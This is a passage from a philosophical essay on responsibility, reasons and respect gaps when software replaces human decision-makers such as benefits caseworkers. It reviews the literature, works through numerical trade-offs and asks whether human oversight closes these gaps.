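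Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why people might wrongly think they have found a gap. Some harms are nobody's fault. In other cases, the people closest to the harm have an excuse, but somebody further away does not. They imagine a large industrial plant where a worker is injured because safety officers and managers failed to put certain measures in place. The people operating the plant are not to blame, but the officers and managers are. Similarly, a company cannot escape blame by building a machine to do its wrongdoing, because it is to blame for setting this up.

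They accuse Himmelreich and others of an "anthropomorphic mistake" because his definition compares the machine with a human who did the same thing. They think a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, and we are not troubled when a young child is not to blame. This is a fair point about the machine, but benefits agencies do not let young children decide claims. If software has replaced a caseworker who could have answered for her mistakes, comparing the two shows what the claimant has lost.

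Veluwenkamp and Hindriks want us to look for control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. They define moral control as the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A person or machine has a control gap when their actual control over what they cause is weaker than the moral control they ought to have, or at least to imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because alcohol has impaired his judgment and reactions, but a sober driver who hits someone because the sun dazzled her may have none. The test is whether the driver or machine exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, and we may reasonably accept less risk from machines than from people.

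A control gap can exist before anything goes wrong, and the people who design, manage and regulate a machine have a duty to close it. They can give the machine and its operators more control, or they can reduce the control it needs, for example by adding safety barriers or keeping drones away from built-up areas.

The idea of a control gap is more useful to engineers and regulators, because they can act on it before anyone is hurt. But it covers only some of the worries behind gap arguments. Software that decides claims as accurately as good caseworkers might have no control gap, yet a claimant could still complain that nobody considered her case, and that complaint is not about the risk of a mistake.

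### Capacities and resentment

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about what makes people responsible. Some philosophers think responsibility depends on capacities such as control and knowledge, so that resentment is at best a good guide to who is responsible. Others follow P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1962 that our practices of resenting and otherwise holding one another responsible are more basic. On this view, people are responsible because treating them as responsible is part of those practices. Its defenders have to explain why young children would not become responsible if most people started blaming them. They usually answer that the resentment must also be fitting.

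Oimann and Tollon sorted seven authors by the language they used. Five put capacities first, of whom Sparrow and Heather Roff believe in responsibility gaps, while John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Himmelreich are sceptical of them. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh put practices first and reject the gaps. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who put practices first and believed in the gaps. They take no position on whether the gaps exist, but conclude that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility and not in the technology.

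Seven authors is a small sample, and five of them share a view about capacities but disagree about the gaps, so the choice of theory does not determine a position on the gaps. The combination that Oimann and Tollon could not find also seems possible. Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for what a robot did but no one is a suitable person to punish. A follower of Strawson could call this a responsibility gap if the resentment were reasonable but had no fitting target.

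People might also come to resent the software. If that resentment were fitting, a follower of Strawson would have to say that the software was responsible. A claimant whose benefit the software had wrongly stopped would gain little from that conclusion, because she would still need the benefits office to repay her and change its procedures.

### Agency without duties

Linda Eggert raises a different problem about machines that act without being moral agents. Suppose a driverless car kills a pedestrian. He had a right not to be killed, but philosophers usually hold that violating a right involves breaching a duty, and the car has no duties. Eggert calls this "agency without duties". If a designer or user breached a duty, we can say they violated the pedestrian's right. The problem is harder when we cannot trace the death to anyone's breach.

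We could regard a death caused by an autonomous machine as bad luck, like being struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this inadequate because she thinks many victims of such machines have had their rights violated, which gives them a stronger claim to compensation than bad luck would. Another response draws on Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a right can be violated even where there is no moral agency. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right, because neither can be subject to a moral constraint. Eggert suspects that Thomson's view will not work for machines either unless we invent a new category of agency for things that can violate duties but cannot really fulfil them. She is also not satisfied with a machine that only behaves as if it had duties, because it would lack moral receptiveness.

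The puzzle arises because we describe the car as the agent that kills the pedestrian. We can ask instead whether the people who put the car on the road were entitled to expose him to this risk. If they were not, they wronged him. If they were, his death raises the same difficulty as a death caused by a careful human driver. She may not have breached any of her duties, and it is debatable whether she violated the victim's right.

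Eggert could reply that this underestimates how independently the car acts. She thinks machines do some things independently and others under human control, so we cannot simply classify them as agents or tools. That may be true, but a pedestrian's right not to be killed does not seem to vary with how independently the car acts.

### The gaps without the word "agent"

If a gap depends on how we define agency, it should disappear when we describe the case without that word. None of the writers above proposes this test. To apply it, we can ask of any decision whether anyone controlled what happened, whether anyone weighed the particular case, and whether anyone attended to the person affected. The table gives the likely answers for five ways of refusing a disability claim.

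| Way of refusing the claim | Did anyone have control? | Did anyone weigh this case? | Did anyone attend to this person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker reads the file and makes a judgment | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A caseworker signs the refusal without reading the file | Yes | No | No |
| Software applies a savings limit set by law | Yes, over the rule | Only cases of this kind, in advance | No |
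| Software judges how disabling the claimant's pain is | Over the risk of a mistake | No | No |
| The agency draws lots | Over the risk of a bad result | No | No |

Most of the responsibility gap disappears, because somebody controlled at least the risk in every case. If the managers had drawn lots, we would not think them less responsible just because they could not predict the result, and it is hard to see why unpredictable software should excuse them more.

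A small part of the gap remains whether or not we call the software an agent. When software makes a mistake that would have been a careless caseworker's fault, there may be nobody to blame. But this means only that nobody was careless, and it isn't clear that this makes the mistake worse. There may also be nobody who can explain the refusal. This is one of the four responsibility gaps, and it doesn't depend on agency either.

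The reasons gap does not depend on how agency is defined. When software assesses the claimant's pain, nobody weighs her case, and the same is true when the agency draws lots. Lots have no goals or beliefs, so this complaint does not require the machine to be partly a moral agent. Robillard could say that the managers decided to draw lots and had reasons for doing so, but they had no reason to refuse this woman rather than her neighbour. The savings limit is different because the legislators considered people with large savings and intended to refuse them all.

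The respect gap remains only if someone owed the claimant individual attention. Susienka would say that judges and doctors owe it to the people in their care. Someone who thinks that fair rules are all the respect an agency owes claimants could accept every "no" in the last column and find nothing wrong. This disagreement is about what people owe each other, so no definition of agency will settle it.

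The word "anyone" does bring agency back in to some extent, as a critic may object, because it covers only things that can weigh a case. If software can do this, the answer to whether anyone weighed the claimant's pain changes to "yes", and the reasons gap closes. Philosophers would still have to decide what weighing a case involves, and Semler, for example, thinks that responding to moral reasons does not require consciousness. But they would be arguing about what the software can do, which experiments can help to answer, rather than whether it should be called an agent.

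### Offices without machines

If machines caused the gaps, institutions without machines should not have them. Robillard thinks it makes no moral difference whether a set of decision procedures is carried out by software or by office workers.

Suppose a claimant qualifies for a benefit if she cannot walk fifty metres, cannot prepare a meal or cannot manage her medicines. Three officials consider her claim. Each thinks she meets exactly one condition, but a different one, so all three believe she should receive the benefit. But they vote on each condition separately. Every condition fails by two votes to one, so the panel refuses the claim.

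List and Pettit have argued that groups can be agents in their own right, partly because a group's procedures can produce decisions that none of its members supports. Here, the three officials on the panel weighed the claim and attended to the claimant, but none of them concluded that the claim should be refused. The refusal resulted from the voting procedure, so the person to question is whoever chose it.

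Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that philosophers have reacted differently to responsibility gaps in groups and in machines. David Copp describes a case in which every member of a group has an excuse. He finds it implausible that nobody is to blame, and concludes that the group itself must be a moral agent. Sparrow also finds it unacceptable that nobody is responsible, but concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply to Copp that the members may have excuses because the people who organised the group failed in their duties, in which case those people are to blame.

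Treating groups differently has some justification, because a company contains people who can understand a complaint, apologise and change how the company works. The benefits software contains no people, but the agency that runs it does.

Public offices can also have reasons and respect gaps by design. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, recall that Max Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine. His ideal official carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Officials give up much of their discretion and in return bear little or no blame as long as they follow the rules. A refusal could pass through several officials without any of them considering whether it was right.

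Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements that allow responsibility to dissipate when a bureaucracy uses AI. They argue that these sinks result from how people design the technology and the institution, and that AI does not make them inevitable. They would treat AI as part of the institution's structure, like its hierarchy and procedures, instead of choosing between treating it as a tool and treating it as something with moral status.

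Machines are therefore not the source of the gaps, though they may make them more common. An office in which nobody considers the claimants may be just as bad as the software. That doesn't excuse the software, but anyone who objects to it because nobody considers the claimants should object to the office too.

But even rule-bound officials differ. Schmitz and Bryson cite Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services depend on officials with different moral outlooks. Such officials correct each other, question instructions and sometimes expose wrongdoing. Kate Vredenburgh compares AI systems to the "indifferent" type of official in Zacka's account, and worries that using the same kind of system everywhere would remove this variety. A claimant who meets an indifferent official on one visit might meet a sympathetic one on the next, but if the same software handles both visits, she will probably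 get the same answer unless the agency employs somebody who is allowed to disagree with the software.

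## How much a gap counts against using a system

A benefits agency might be right to use software even if the software leaves a gap that a good caseworker would not, depending on how much the gap counts. The gap could be an absolute bar, so that no improvement in results would justify the software. It could be a pro tanto reason against the software, which better results could outweigh. Or it could be no reason at all, so the agency would only have to compare things like accuracy, speed and cost.

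Purves and his co-authors claimed only a pro tanto reason against autonomous weapons. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) comes closer to an absolute bar on autonomous machines in general. It argues that nothing should have freedom of action unless it can recognise others' right to the same freedom and is open to blame or punishment when it undermines their rights. Autonomous machines fail this test, but so do guide dogs, and we let guide dogs lead people across roads because they are well trained and somebody is in charge of each one. The principle is more plausible as a bar on leaving machines unsupervised than as a bar on using them.

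Any absolute bar also seems implausible in extreme cases. If software would prevent a thousand wrongful refusals and cause only one that nobody could answer for, it is hard to believe that the agency must not use it.

### Putting wrongs right

Eggert finds a common assumption in the debate about responsibility gaps, which she calls the Accountability Condition. It holds that we may let a machine decide whom to harm only if somebody can be accountable for the harm. Sparrow and many of his critics accept the condition, but he concludes that autonomous weapons fail it, while they argue that the weapons meet it. Christian List similarly demands that someone accept liability before an AI system goes on the market.

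Eggert defends the condition by arguing that putting wrongs right has value in itself. She accepts that victims can have a claim to compensation even if nobody is morally responsible, as they do when a wrongdoer has died. The duty to pay might then fall on whoever caused the harm, benefited from it or can afford to help. But she thinks the world is in better moral order when wrongdoers make amends themselves, and automation can make that impossible.

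Eggert argues that the value of repairing a harm does not make the harm any more permissible, so arranging to pay claimants later would not make it any more permissible for the agency to refuse them wrongly.

Eggert takes another objection more seriously. Machines may cause less harm than people do, and we would then have to choose between reducing harm and being able to rectify it. Suppose surgeons at a hospital make ten fatal mistakes a year and a surgical robot would make four. If the hospital rejects the robot so that every bereaved family will have a surgeon to hold responsible, six more patients die each year. Eggert says it would seem "fetishistic" to prefer more harm just because the duty to make amends would then have a firmer basis. That preference would treat the six patients as a means of preserving the practice of making amends. It would also put the priorities in the wrong order,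 because we care whether a harm was wrongful only because people have rights, and those rights require first that we don't harm them.

This seems decisive against the Accountability Condition as an absolute bar, but a gap could still be a pro tanto reason against using a system. If the robot and the surgeons made the same number of fatal mistakes, the families' interest in having someone to answer for the deaths would be a good reason to keep the surgeons. Eggert thinks this reason is stronger in some cases than in others. It is probably weaker for a benefits agency than for a hospital, because the agency can repay the money it wrongly withheld, whether or not anybody was at fault.

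### An act that changes when a machine does it

Eggert's footbridge puzzle suggests that a gap might count in favour of using a machine, since a robot that pushes the man in front of the trolley lacks the attitude that may make a person's push worse. She thinks the difference between doing harm and allowing it may work in the same way. Hitting someone on the head is worse than failing to catch a branch that falls on him, partly because of what each shows about the agent. So a robot might be permitted to push the man when a person is not. If it is, it is hard to see how stationing the robot on the bridge could be wrong, but also how a person who may not push the man herself could be allowed to have a robot do it.

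Eggert suggests relying on reasons that concern the victim. For example, a weapon could follow a rule never to kill civilians, which doesn't refer to anyone's attitude. A similar approach works for benefits. Suppose an agency's software learns to refuse a few honest claimants each month because this frightens off dishonest ones. A caseworker who did this on purpose would be using the honest claimants, though the software may not be. The refusals still wrong these claimants, because they were entitled to the money. A manager who discovers the pattern and lets it continue is also using them. The software's lack of an attitude therefore removes at most one of several objections.

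Automation can also make a permissible act impermissible. A driver may, within limits, protect her own life at the expense of strangers. A government that sets rules for driverless cars has to value every citizen's life equally, so it may have to forbid a car to protect its passenger in ways that would be permissible if she were driving. Eggert concludes that the principles for machines differ from those for people. In this case, though, the difference seems to arise because the government is now making the choice, and governments already had duties of impartiality.

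She also argues that machines should follow stricter rules than soldiers, because we sometimes excuse soldiers who kill the wrong people under pressure, but a machine cannot be excused. This does not follow, because a soldier with an excuse has still done something impermissible. The same rule can apply to both, even though only the soldier can be excused for breaking it.

### Doubts that a gap matters

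In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) thinks that responsibility gaps would be fairly harmless if they existed. He defines a gap as a case where an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unjust to blame anyone for what the system did. By this definition, there is no gap if somebody was careless or malicious.

Königs uses this to answer the fear that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour. The threat of blame, claims for damages and punishment gives manufacturers and operators reason to be careful, and an engineer who sends out a driverless vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks could still face all three. A gap would protect only people who had taken due care, who don't need to be deterred.

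This is correct if we can tell who took care. But when software is opaque and experts disagree about how much testing is enough, a careless supplier can pass for a careful one. Suppliers will know this, so they will have less incentive to take care, even though there is no gap on Königs's definition. An agency could strengthen that incentive by requiring its supplier to keep records of every test, which would cost far less than giving up the software.

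Königs also rejects Sparrow's view that war is unjust unless someone is responsible for the deaths. The usual rules for fighting justly require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion, and use the least harmful means. A weapon could satisfy all of these without anyone being responsible for what it does, so Sparrow needs an extra rule, which he bases on respect for the enemy. Königs thinks the message an army sends by using autonomous weapons is at best a weak reason against them, and that saving even one life would matter more. He adds that governments could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people the weapons kill.

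A monument would leave the relatives' questions unanswered, as would the funeral that Lauwaert and Oimann proposed. The comparison with saving a life is a stronger argument. It shows that Sparrow's rule is not absolute, because saving one life can outweigh the reason behind it. That reason could still decide the choice between two weapons that were equally safe for civilians.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by its nature, just as a calamity is. Nobody who understands the word "calamity" would say that one had occurred but was nothing to worry about. Champagne says Königs's position would be an obvious contradiction if Matthias had called his discovery the "responsibility problem". But Königs defines a gap as a situation in which nobody is to blame, and such situations are not always bad. For example, nobody is to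 blame when rain spoils a picnic. Choosing a name that implies the absence of blame matters does not show that it does.

Champagne also objects that due care is impossible with a truly autonomous machine, because nobody can foresee and limit what it will do. He compares such a machine to a revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, which fires cartoon cowboys that can choose their own direction, and asks whether we would give these guns to the police. Surely we would not, and we would blame a police chief who did. This example seems to support Königs, because the person who releases a machine is easier to blame the less predictable the machine is.

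A better reply is that victims want more than blame. If Kiener is right that careful people must still answer for the harm they help to cause, a claimant can demand a response from the agency even in the blameless cases that Königs has in mind. She loses something important if nobody responds, but on this view she is owed a response, so the remaining gap is smaller than Sparrow feared.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks whether the practice of blaming people is worth protecting. Philosophers have credited it with deterring wrongdoing, teaching people to notice moral reasons, and making wrongdoers understand what they did. Gogoshin argues that the practice is deeply flawed and often harmful, and that AI does not threaten the benefits we should care about. If this is right, claimants lose very little when software replaces a caseworker they could have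 blamed. That removes an objection to software, but it isn't a reason to prefer it.

### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and welcomes some gaps. He focuses on tragic choices, in which a person can meet one moral obligation only by sacrificing another that still binds her. For example, a doctor who has time to save only one of two patients must fail the other.

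Some philosophers deny that this is possible, because they think nobody can be obliged to do what she cannot do. Danaher answers with a comparison from Bernard Williams, who thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If a man believes he married on a Friday and a calendar shows him it was a Saturday, he gives up the false belief. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and chooses Aruba, he may still wish he had seen New York. Similarly, the doctor may have chosen well and still feel that she failed the patient who died.

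According to Danaher, people cope with tragic choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that nothing was lost, which is comfortable but false. They can accept responsibility, but then they often suffer more guilt and blame than they deserve. Or they can pass the choice to someone else, who then has to bear it. Social media companies do something like this when they employ moderators to look at disturbing material all day so that their users don't have to.

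As far as anyone knows, a machine does not suffer from making tragic choices. Danaher concludes that we could sometimes relieve everyone of the burden by delegating such a choice to a machine, as long as we do not then hold whoever delegated it responsible. He applies this only to reliable systems, and warns that people who delegate too often may lose the ability to make moral judgments.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that delegation removes any responsibility. If the managers of a hospital let a machine divide their budget, he thinks they are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. One of Danaher's answers is that people should not be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice in the first place. This weakens his own case, because if the managers would not have deserved blame for dividing the budget, using the machine does not save them from any deserved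 blame. It might spare them guilt and unfair accusations, which is a benefit, but they could get the same benefit if other people judged them more fairly.

The patients who lost out would also want to know why. Defenders of algorithms often say that a computer forces its users to state openly how they weigh one value against another. Danaher replies that designers can avoid this by building systems that do not reveal the weighting, and that this is sometimes preferable. Such a system might be easier for the managers, but patients would be even less likely to get an explanation.

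His argument covers few individual benefit decisions. Refusing a benefit to a woman who meets the conditions is a mistake, and the agency could have avoided it without sacrificing anyone else. Deciding how to divide a fixed budget between disabled people and their carers could be a tragic choice, but voters in a democracy also expect someone to defend that kind of choice.

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) argue without relying on tragic choices. They imagine a government that must choose between human officials and an AI system to assess applications for financial aid, where both would make roughly the same number and kinds of mistakes. Mainz and colleagues count it in the AI system's favour that it spares officials from being wrongdoers. They think wrongdoers' lives go worse in a way that is separate from any guilt and punishment they may suffer.

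To show this, they adapt a case from the philosopher Victor Tadros. Your daughter Anna and another woman, Dora, have killed each other in a fight. One attacked wrongfully and the other defended herself, and only you will ever see the evidence of who attacked. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that she was not the attacker. Neither punishment nor guilt can explain this hope, so being a wrongdoer seems bad in itself for the wrongdoer.

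The example is persuasive about a violent attack, but less so about a caseworker who skips a page of a file. Critics can also say that officials' lives go better when they do the right thing, and that automation removes this benefit too. Mainz and colleagues offer two replies. In one, they suppose that each correct decision is worth 10 to the person who makes it and each wrong decision is worth −10 to her. If she decides correctly only four times in ten, her average is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 10) = −2. Nobody is responsible for the AI system's decisions, so their average is 0, which is better.

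This reply works only if people are wrong more often than they are right. Caseworkers who decide nine claims in ten correctly would average (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8, and the same reasoning would favour keeping them. Mainz and colleagues therefore need their other reply, that doing wrong can matter more than doing right. They point out that most of us would rather assess two job applications correctly than assess three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice. That is plausible, but for these caseworkers a wrong decision would have to be more than nine times as bad as a correct one is good. A racist rejection may well be that bad, though a careless slip probably is not.

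Mainz and colleagues value having fewer people do wrong. Better training or error-free software could achieve this without a gap. Their argument is most convincing where neither is available and the officials are as bad as the two recruiters in another of their examples, who reject Black applicants out of racism and cannot be replaced by other people.

### Ten thousand claims

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claims to decide. Its caseworkers would make 1,000 errors and its software 400. Each error does one unit of harm. Assume at first that somebody answers for every error the caseworkers make and nobody answers for the software's errors.

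Let the badness of an error itself be 1, and let *w* be the added badness when nobody answers for it. The total is then 1,000 for the caseworkers' errors and 400(1 + *w*) for the software's. These are equal when *w* = 1.5, so the responsibility gap outweighs the software's greater accuracy only if having nobody to answer for an error is more than one and a half times as bad as the error itself. For that to be true of a claimant who had wrongly lost £5,000, they would have to mind having nobody to answer for the error more than losing another £7,500. Some claimants might, but it would be surprising if most did.

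The reasons gap and the respect gap can arise even when a decision is correct. Let *r* be how bad the missing reasons or respect in each automated decision is, where an error counts as 1. The software's total becomes 400(1 + *w*) + 10,000*r*. If *w* is 0, the totals are equal when *r* = 0.06, so the caseworkers are as good a choice if the gap in each automated decision is only about a seventeenth as bad as an error.

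From one claimant's position, the caseworkers have a 10 per cent chance of getting her claim wrong and the software has a 4 per cent chance. If *r* is 0.06, having a caseworker decide is worth the extra 6 percentage points of risk. Many people who depend on the money would probably disagree, though someone who had spent years trying to make officials listen might accept the risk.

Now suppose that the software improves while the caseworkers stay the same.

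| Errors the software makes | Value of *w* at which the totals are equal, if *r* = 0 | Value of *r* at which the totals are equal, if *w* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 0 | None | 0.10 |

The weight of the responsibility gap grows with the number of errors, so it shrinks as accuracy improves and reaches zero if the software makes no mistakes. The weight of the reasons and respect gaps grows with the number of decisions, so it stays at 10,000*r* however accurate the software becomes. If *r* is more than 0.10, the agency should keep caseworkers who get one claim in ten wrong even if the software never makes a mistake. Cheap software may also increase this weight, because an agency that once reviewed each claim every year could start to review it every month.

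Caseworkers can leave gaps too, so assuming that only software does is too generous to them. If they decide half the claims without properly considering them, their total is 1,000 + 5,000*r*, and *r* has to reach 0.12 before they are as good a choice as the original software. Similarly, if nobody answers for 300 of their errors, *w* has to reach 6 before they match it. The argument about wrongdoers also favours the software. If each caseworker error counts for an extra 0.2 because it is bad for her to have made it, the original figure for *w* rises from 1.5 to 2.

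### Why a defender of rights would reject the sum

In the sum, a benefit to one claimant can make up for a harm to another. But the 400 people whose claims the software gets wrong need not be among the 1,000 whose claims the caseworkers would have got wrong. Suppose that only 100 people are in both groups. The software then spares 900 people an error but gets 300 claims wrong that the caseworkers would have got right. That is 600 fewer errors in total, but each of the 300 can object that the benefit to others does not compensate her for the error in her own claim.

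Eggert notices the same thing about driverless cars. They may save people whom drunk or tired drivers would have killed, but kill others who would have survived. Danaher's account of tragic choices helps explain why this matters. If every person is unique and equally valuable, an agency cannot fulfil its duty to one claimant by doing its duty to another.

The objection is stronger for *r*. If people have a right to a human decision, using the software violates that right 10,000 times, and the agency cannot excuse this by showing that *r* is below 0.06. Similarly, a court that convicted people without a trial could not defend itself by proving that its guesses were more accurate than jury verdicts.

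However, considering rights does not always favour the caseworkers. Claimants who meet the conditions have a right to the benefit, and in this example the caseworkers violate that right more often. An agency that keeps the caseworkers has to explain to the people they wrongly refuse why a human decision mattered more than the money. Even if rights do not belong in a sum, the agency still has to decide which right should give way.

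Someone who rejects totals might still accept the software if each claimant had reason to accept it. If errors fall at random, the software reduces everyone's risk from 10 to 4 per cent, and the agency can justify it to each claimant without mentioning the others. But the 300 may have something in common. If the software often misjudges rare illnesses, a woman who has one might face a 30 per cent risk of error instead of 10 per cent. She could fairly object that the agency had made other people safer by putting her at greater risk, and the agency would have to decide claims like hers another way.

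## Whether human oversight closes the gaps

If software misjudges some claims, a benefits agency can have an official check each decision before telling the claimant. Laws on automated decisions rely heavily on this remedy. But an official with the power to overrule the software might not understand it, have time to disagree with it, or think about the claimant at all.

### Meaningful human control

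The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a general standard with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and appreciate her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

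These conditions are adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which holds people responsible if they can respond to reasons and if the process behind their action is their own. "System" here includes the people and institutions around the software. A benefits program that doesn't account for exhaustion could therefore be part of a system that tracks it, if caseworkers reliably correct the program.

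A system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. The woman spends a day in bed after walking fifty metres. The agency tracks her exhaustion if it pays her because of it and would refuse someone who walked just as far but recovered in ten minutes.

A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Software might respond to all the right facts even though nobody at the agency understands it, or a manager might fully understand software that doesn't take exhaustion into account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of failed tracing, in which an organisation assigns responsibility to a manager who doesn't understand the system and can't change it.

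### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) points out that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because it could refer to the motivating reasons people act on or to the normative reasons that really count in favour of acting. Most writers on meaningful human control have assumed something like the first, and describe systems that follow people's intentions and plans. For example, if a driver intends to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work, her car should serve the wider plans as well as the immediate one.

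Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake. The standard gets its appeal from theories on which control means being able to act on good reasons. A drug addict acts on her desires and beliefs, so she has motivating reasons, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons she has to stop. Similarly, if the head of a benefits agency wanted to save money by wearing down people with complicated illnesses, software that served this aim would track her motives perfectly without being under the kind of control the standard is meant to secure.

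In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) replies that we sometimes want machines to follow bad reasons. If a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Designers could address this by limiting the reasons a car considers. The problem seems smaller for public agencies, because a manager who spends public money under a statute has no comparable right to have her bad plans carried out.

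Veluwenkamp also asks whether tracking can show who is responsible. On many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If the claimant's suffering gives the manager, the supplier and the minister the same reason to help her, software that responds to that reason tracks the reasons of all three. Tracking then cannot show which of them should answer for a mistake. Veluwenkamp prefers to leave responsibility to the tracing condition.

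In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that people's roles give them reasons of their own. The head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. The head of disability benefits has a reason to get these claims right that the supplier's accountant doesn't. Where roles are clear, this helps identify who ought to be in control, but we would still have to find out whether the head of benefits understood the software and could change it.

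### When the reasons leave several options open

Both conditions are harder to meet when the relevant reasons do not favour one option. Kozlovski uses Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career may be better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but often it would not.

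Kozlovski thinks such choices are common. He imagines an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages and poor conditions, and who could reasonably either negotiate with them or punish them. It would be absurd to give each consideration a precise weight and calculate the ideal response. Software that always recommends one option has to use such weights, even if nothing in morality corresponds to them.

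This also affects tracing. Suppose software recommends giving a donated organ to the younger of two patients because of her age. The doctor can repeat that explanation, but cannot say why age mattered more than the facts that favoured the older patient. The doctor may be able to confirm that the software didn't rely on anything plainly wrong, such as race. Kozlovski thinks this could be enough to decide whether to blame the doctor, but not enough for the doctor to justify the choice. He also worries that people who see several reasonable options will have little motivation to question the one the software suggests.

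One solution is to choose a more precise criterion, even if the choice is partly arbitrary. Another comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that a person can give herself a new reason for an option by committing to it. This idea is attractive for careers but less so for benefits. If one caseworker commits herself to a generous view of exhaustion and her colleague to a strict one, the result depends on who handles the claim. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) call this "benefits roulette" in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, and American claimants already face it without any AI. It would be fairer for legislators or the agency to settle the question publicly for everyone. People would then have made the choice, even if software applied it to each claim.

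### What a signature covers

A hypothetical official has to approve 120 refusals in an eight-hour day, which gives her at most four minutes for each. Her screen shows a name, a recommendation and a button.

Closing the responsibility gap requires control and knowledge. On paper, the person reviewing the software's recommendations has both. She may reject any recommendation without asking permission, she has completed a training course, and she knows that the software is wrong about 4 per cent of the time. If a refusal turns out to be mistaken, the agency can say who made it.

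Closing the reasons gap requires more, because the reviewer has to judge the case herself. She must conclude from the evidence that refusal is justified, and she must be someone who would have decided differently if the evidence had been different. If she signs because the software is usually right, she has a reason, but it is the same one for every claimant. Brand and Nannini (2023) argue in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* that someone who approves an opaque recommendation acts as the system's instrument, since the only reason she can give is that the AI recommended it.

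They also call such approval arbitrary, which seems too strong, since a doctor who trusts an accurate blood test isn't acting arbitrarily. But the test gives the doctor a fact, and she still has to decide on the treatment. The output of the official's software is already a judgment about whether the claimant is exhausted enough for other people to owe her support. If the official adds nothing to it, no person has made that judgment.

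To close the respect gap, the official has to attend to the claimant as a person. On Susienka's account, the official would have to bear the moral weight of the refusal, knowing what it will mean for this woman. The official learns almost nothing about the claimant from a name and a recommendation, but four minutes might be enough if the screen opened with the claimant's own letter and the official read it.

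So her signature can satisfy the first requirement on paper while she meets neither of the other two. She may not really meet the first either, because she can't use her power to reject recommendations well if she has no way to tell which ones are wrong.

People can oversee some automated decisions without looking at each case. For AI agents that take too many small steps for anyone to approve each one, Baum and colleagues propose that a person set the agent's purposes and limits in advance and specify when it must hand a decision back to her. She would then inspect the results and revise her instructions. In their example, an AI secretary turns down meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students who need supervision. Checking the refusals one at a time would probably not reveal this.

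A benefits agency could use the same method to find that its software treats people with rare illnesses badly. Baum and colleagues would hold the person in charge answerable for harm even if she was not at fault, so claimants would have somebody to question. But nobody would judge or attend to a particular claim unless one of the conditions sent it to a caseworker.

### Explaining the software's reasons

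An official might do more than sign the refusal letter if she knew why the software recommended a refusal. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that she often cannot be responsible for the decision without such an explanation.

They consider Herbert, a manager who uses software to help him choose between job applicants. The software recommends rejecting April because she is a Black woman. Herbert follows the recommendation because he reasonably believes that the software, which an accreditation body has approved, is unbiased. They argue that he is responsible for an action only under descriptions that he is in a position to know are true of it. If someone turns on a light and an unforeseeable fault electrocutes her neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly,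 Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.

The developers may not be to blame either, because they may have been unable to foresee this result or may have built the least biased system anyone could. Baum and colleagues think April should still be able to demand that somebody acknowledge the wrong and make amends, unlike a person harmed by a natural disaster. This is why they want Herbert to make the final decision, but his involvement achieves little if his ignorance excuses him.

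An explanation could remove the excuse. If Herbert learned that the software relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and that she lived in a mainly Black neighbourhood. He would then have grounds to suspect discrimination and could fairly be blamed for ignoring them.

In the argument's next case, Herbert ranks April among the best three applicants and the software does not. The software may be biased, or its ranking may reflect a pattern of people with her combination of qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. The dilemma is that having both rankings seems pointless if they agree, and Herbert doesn't know which to trust if they disagree.

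The first half of the dilemma overlooks that agreement is useful evidence. Suppose Herbert and the software each answer a yes-or-no question correctly nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 81 per cent of the time and both are wrong 1 per cent of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 99 per cent of the time. However, an official who sees the recommendation first will not be independent of it.

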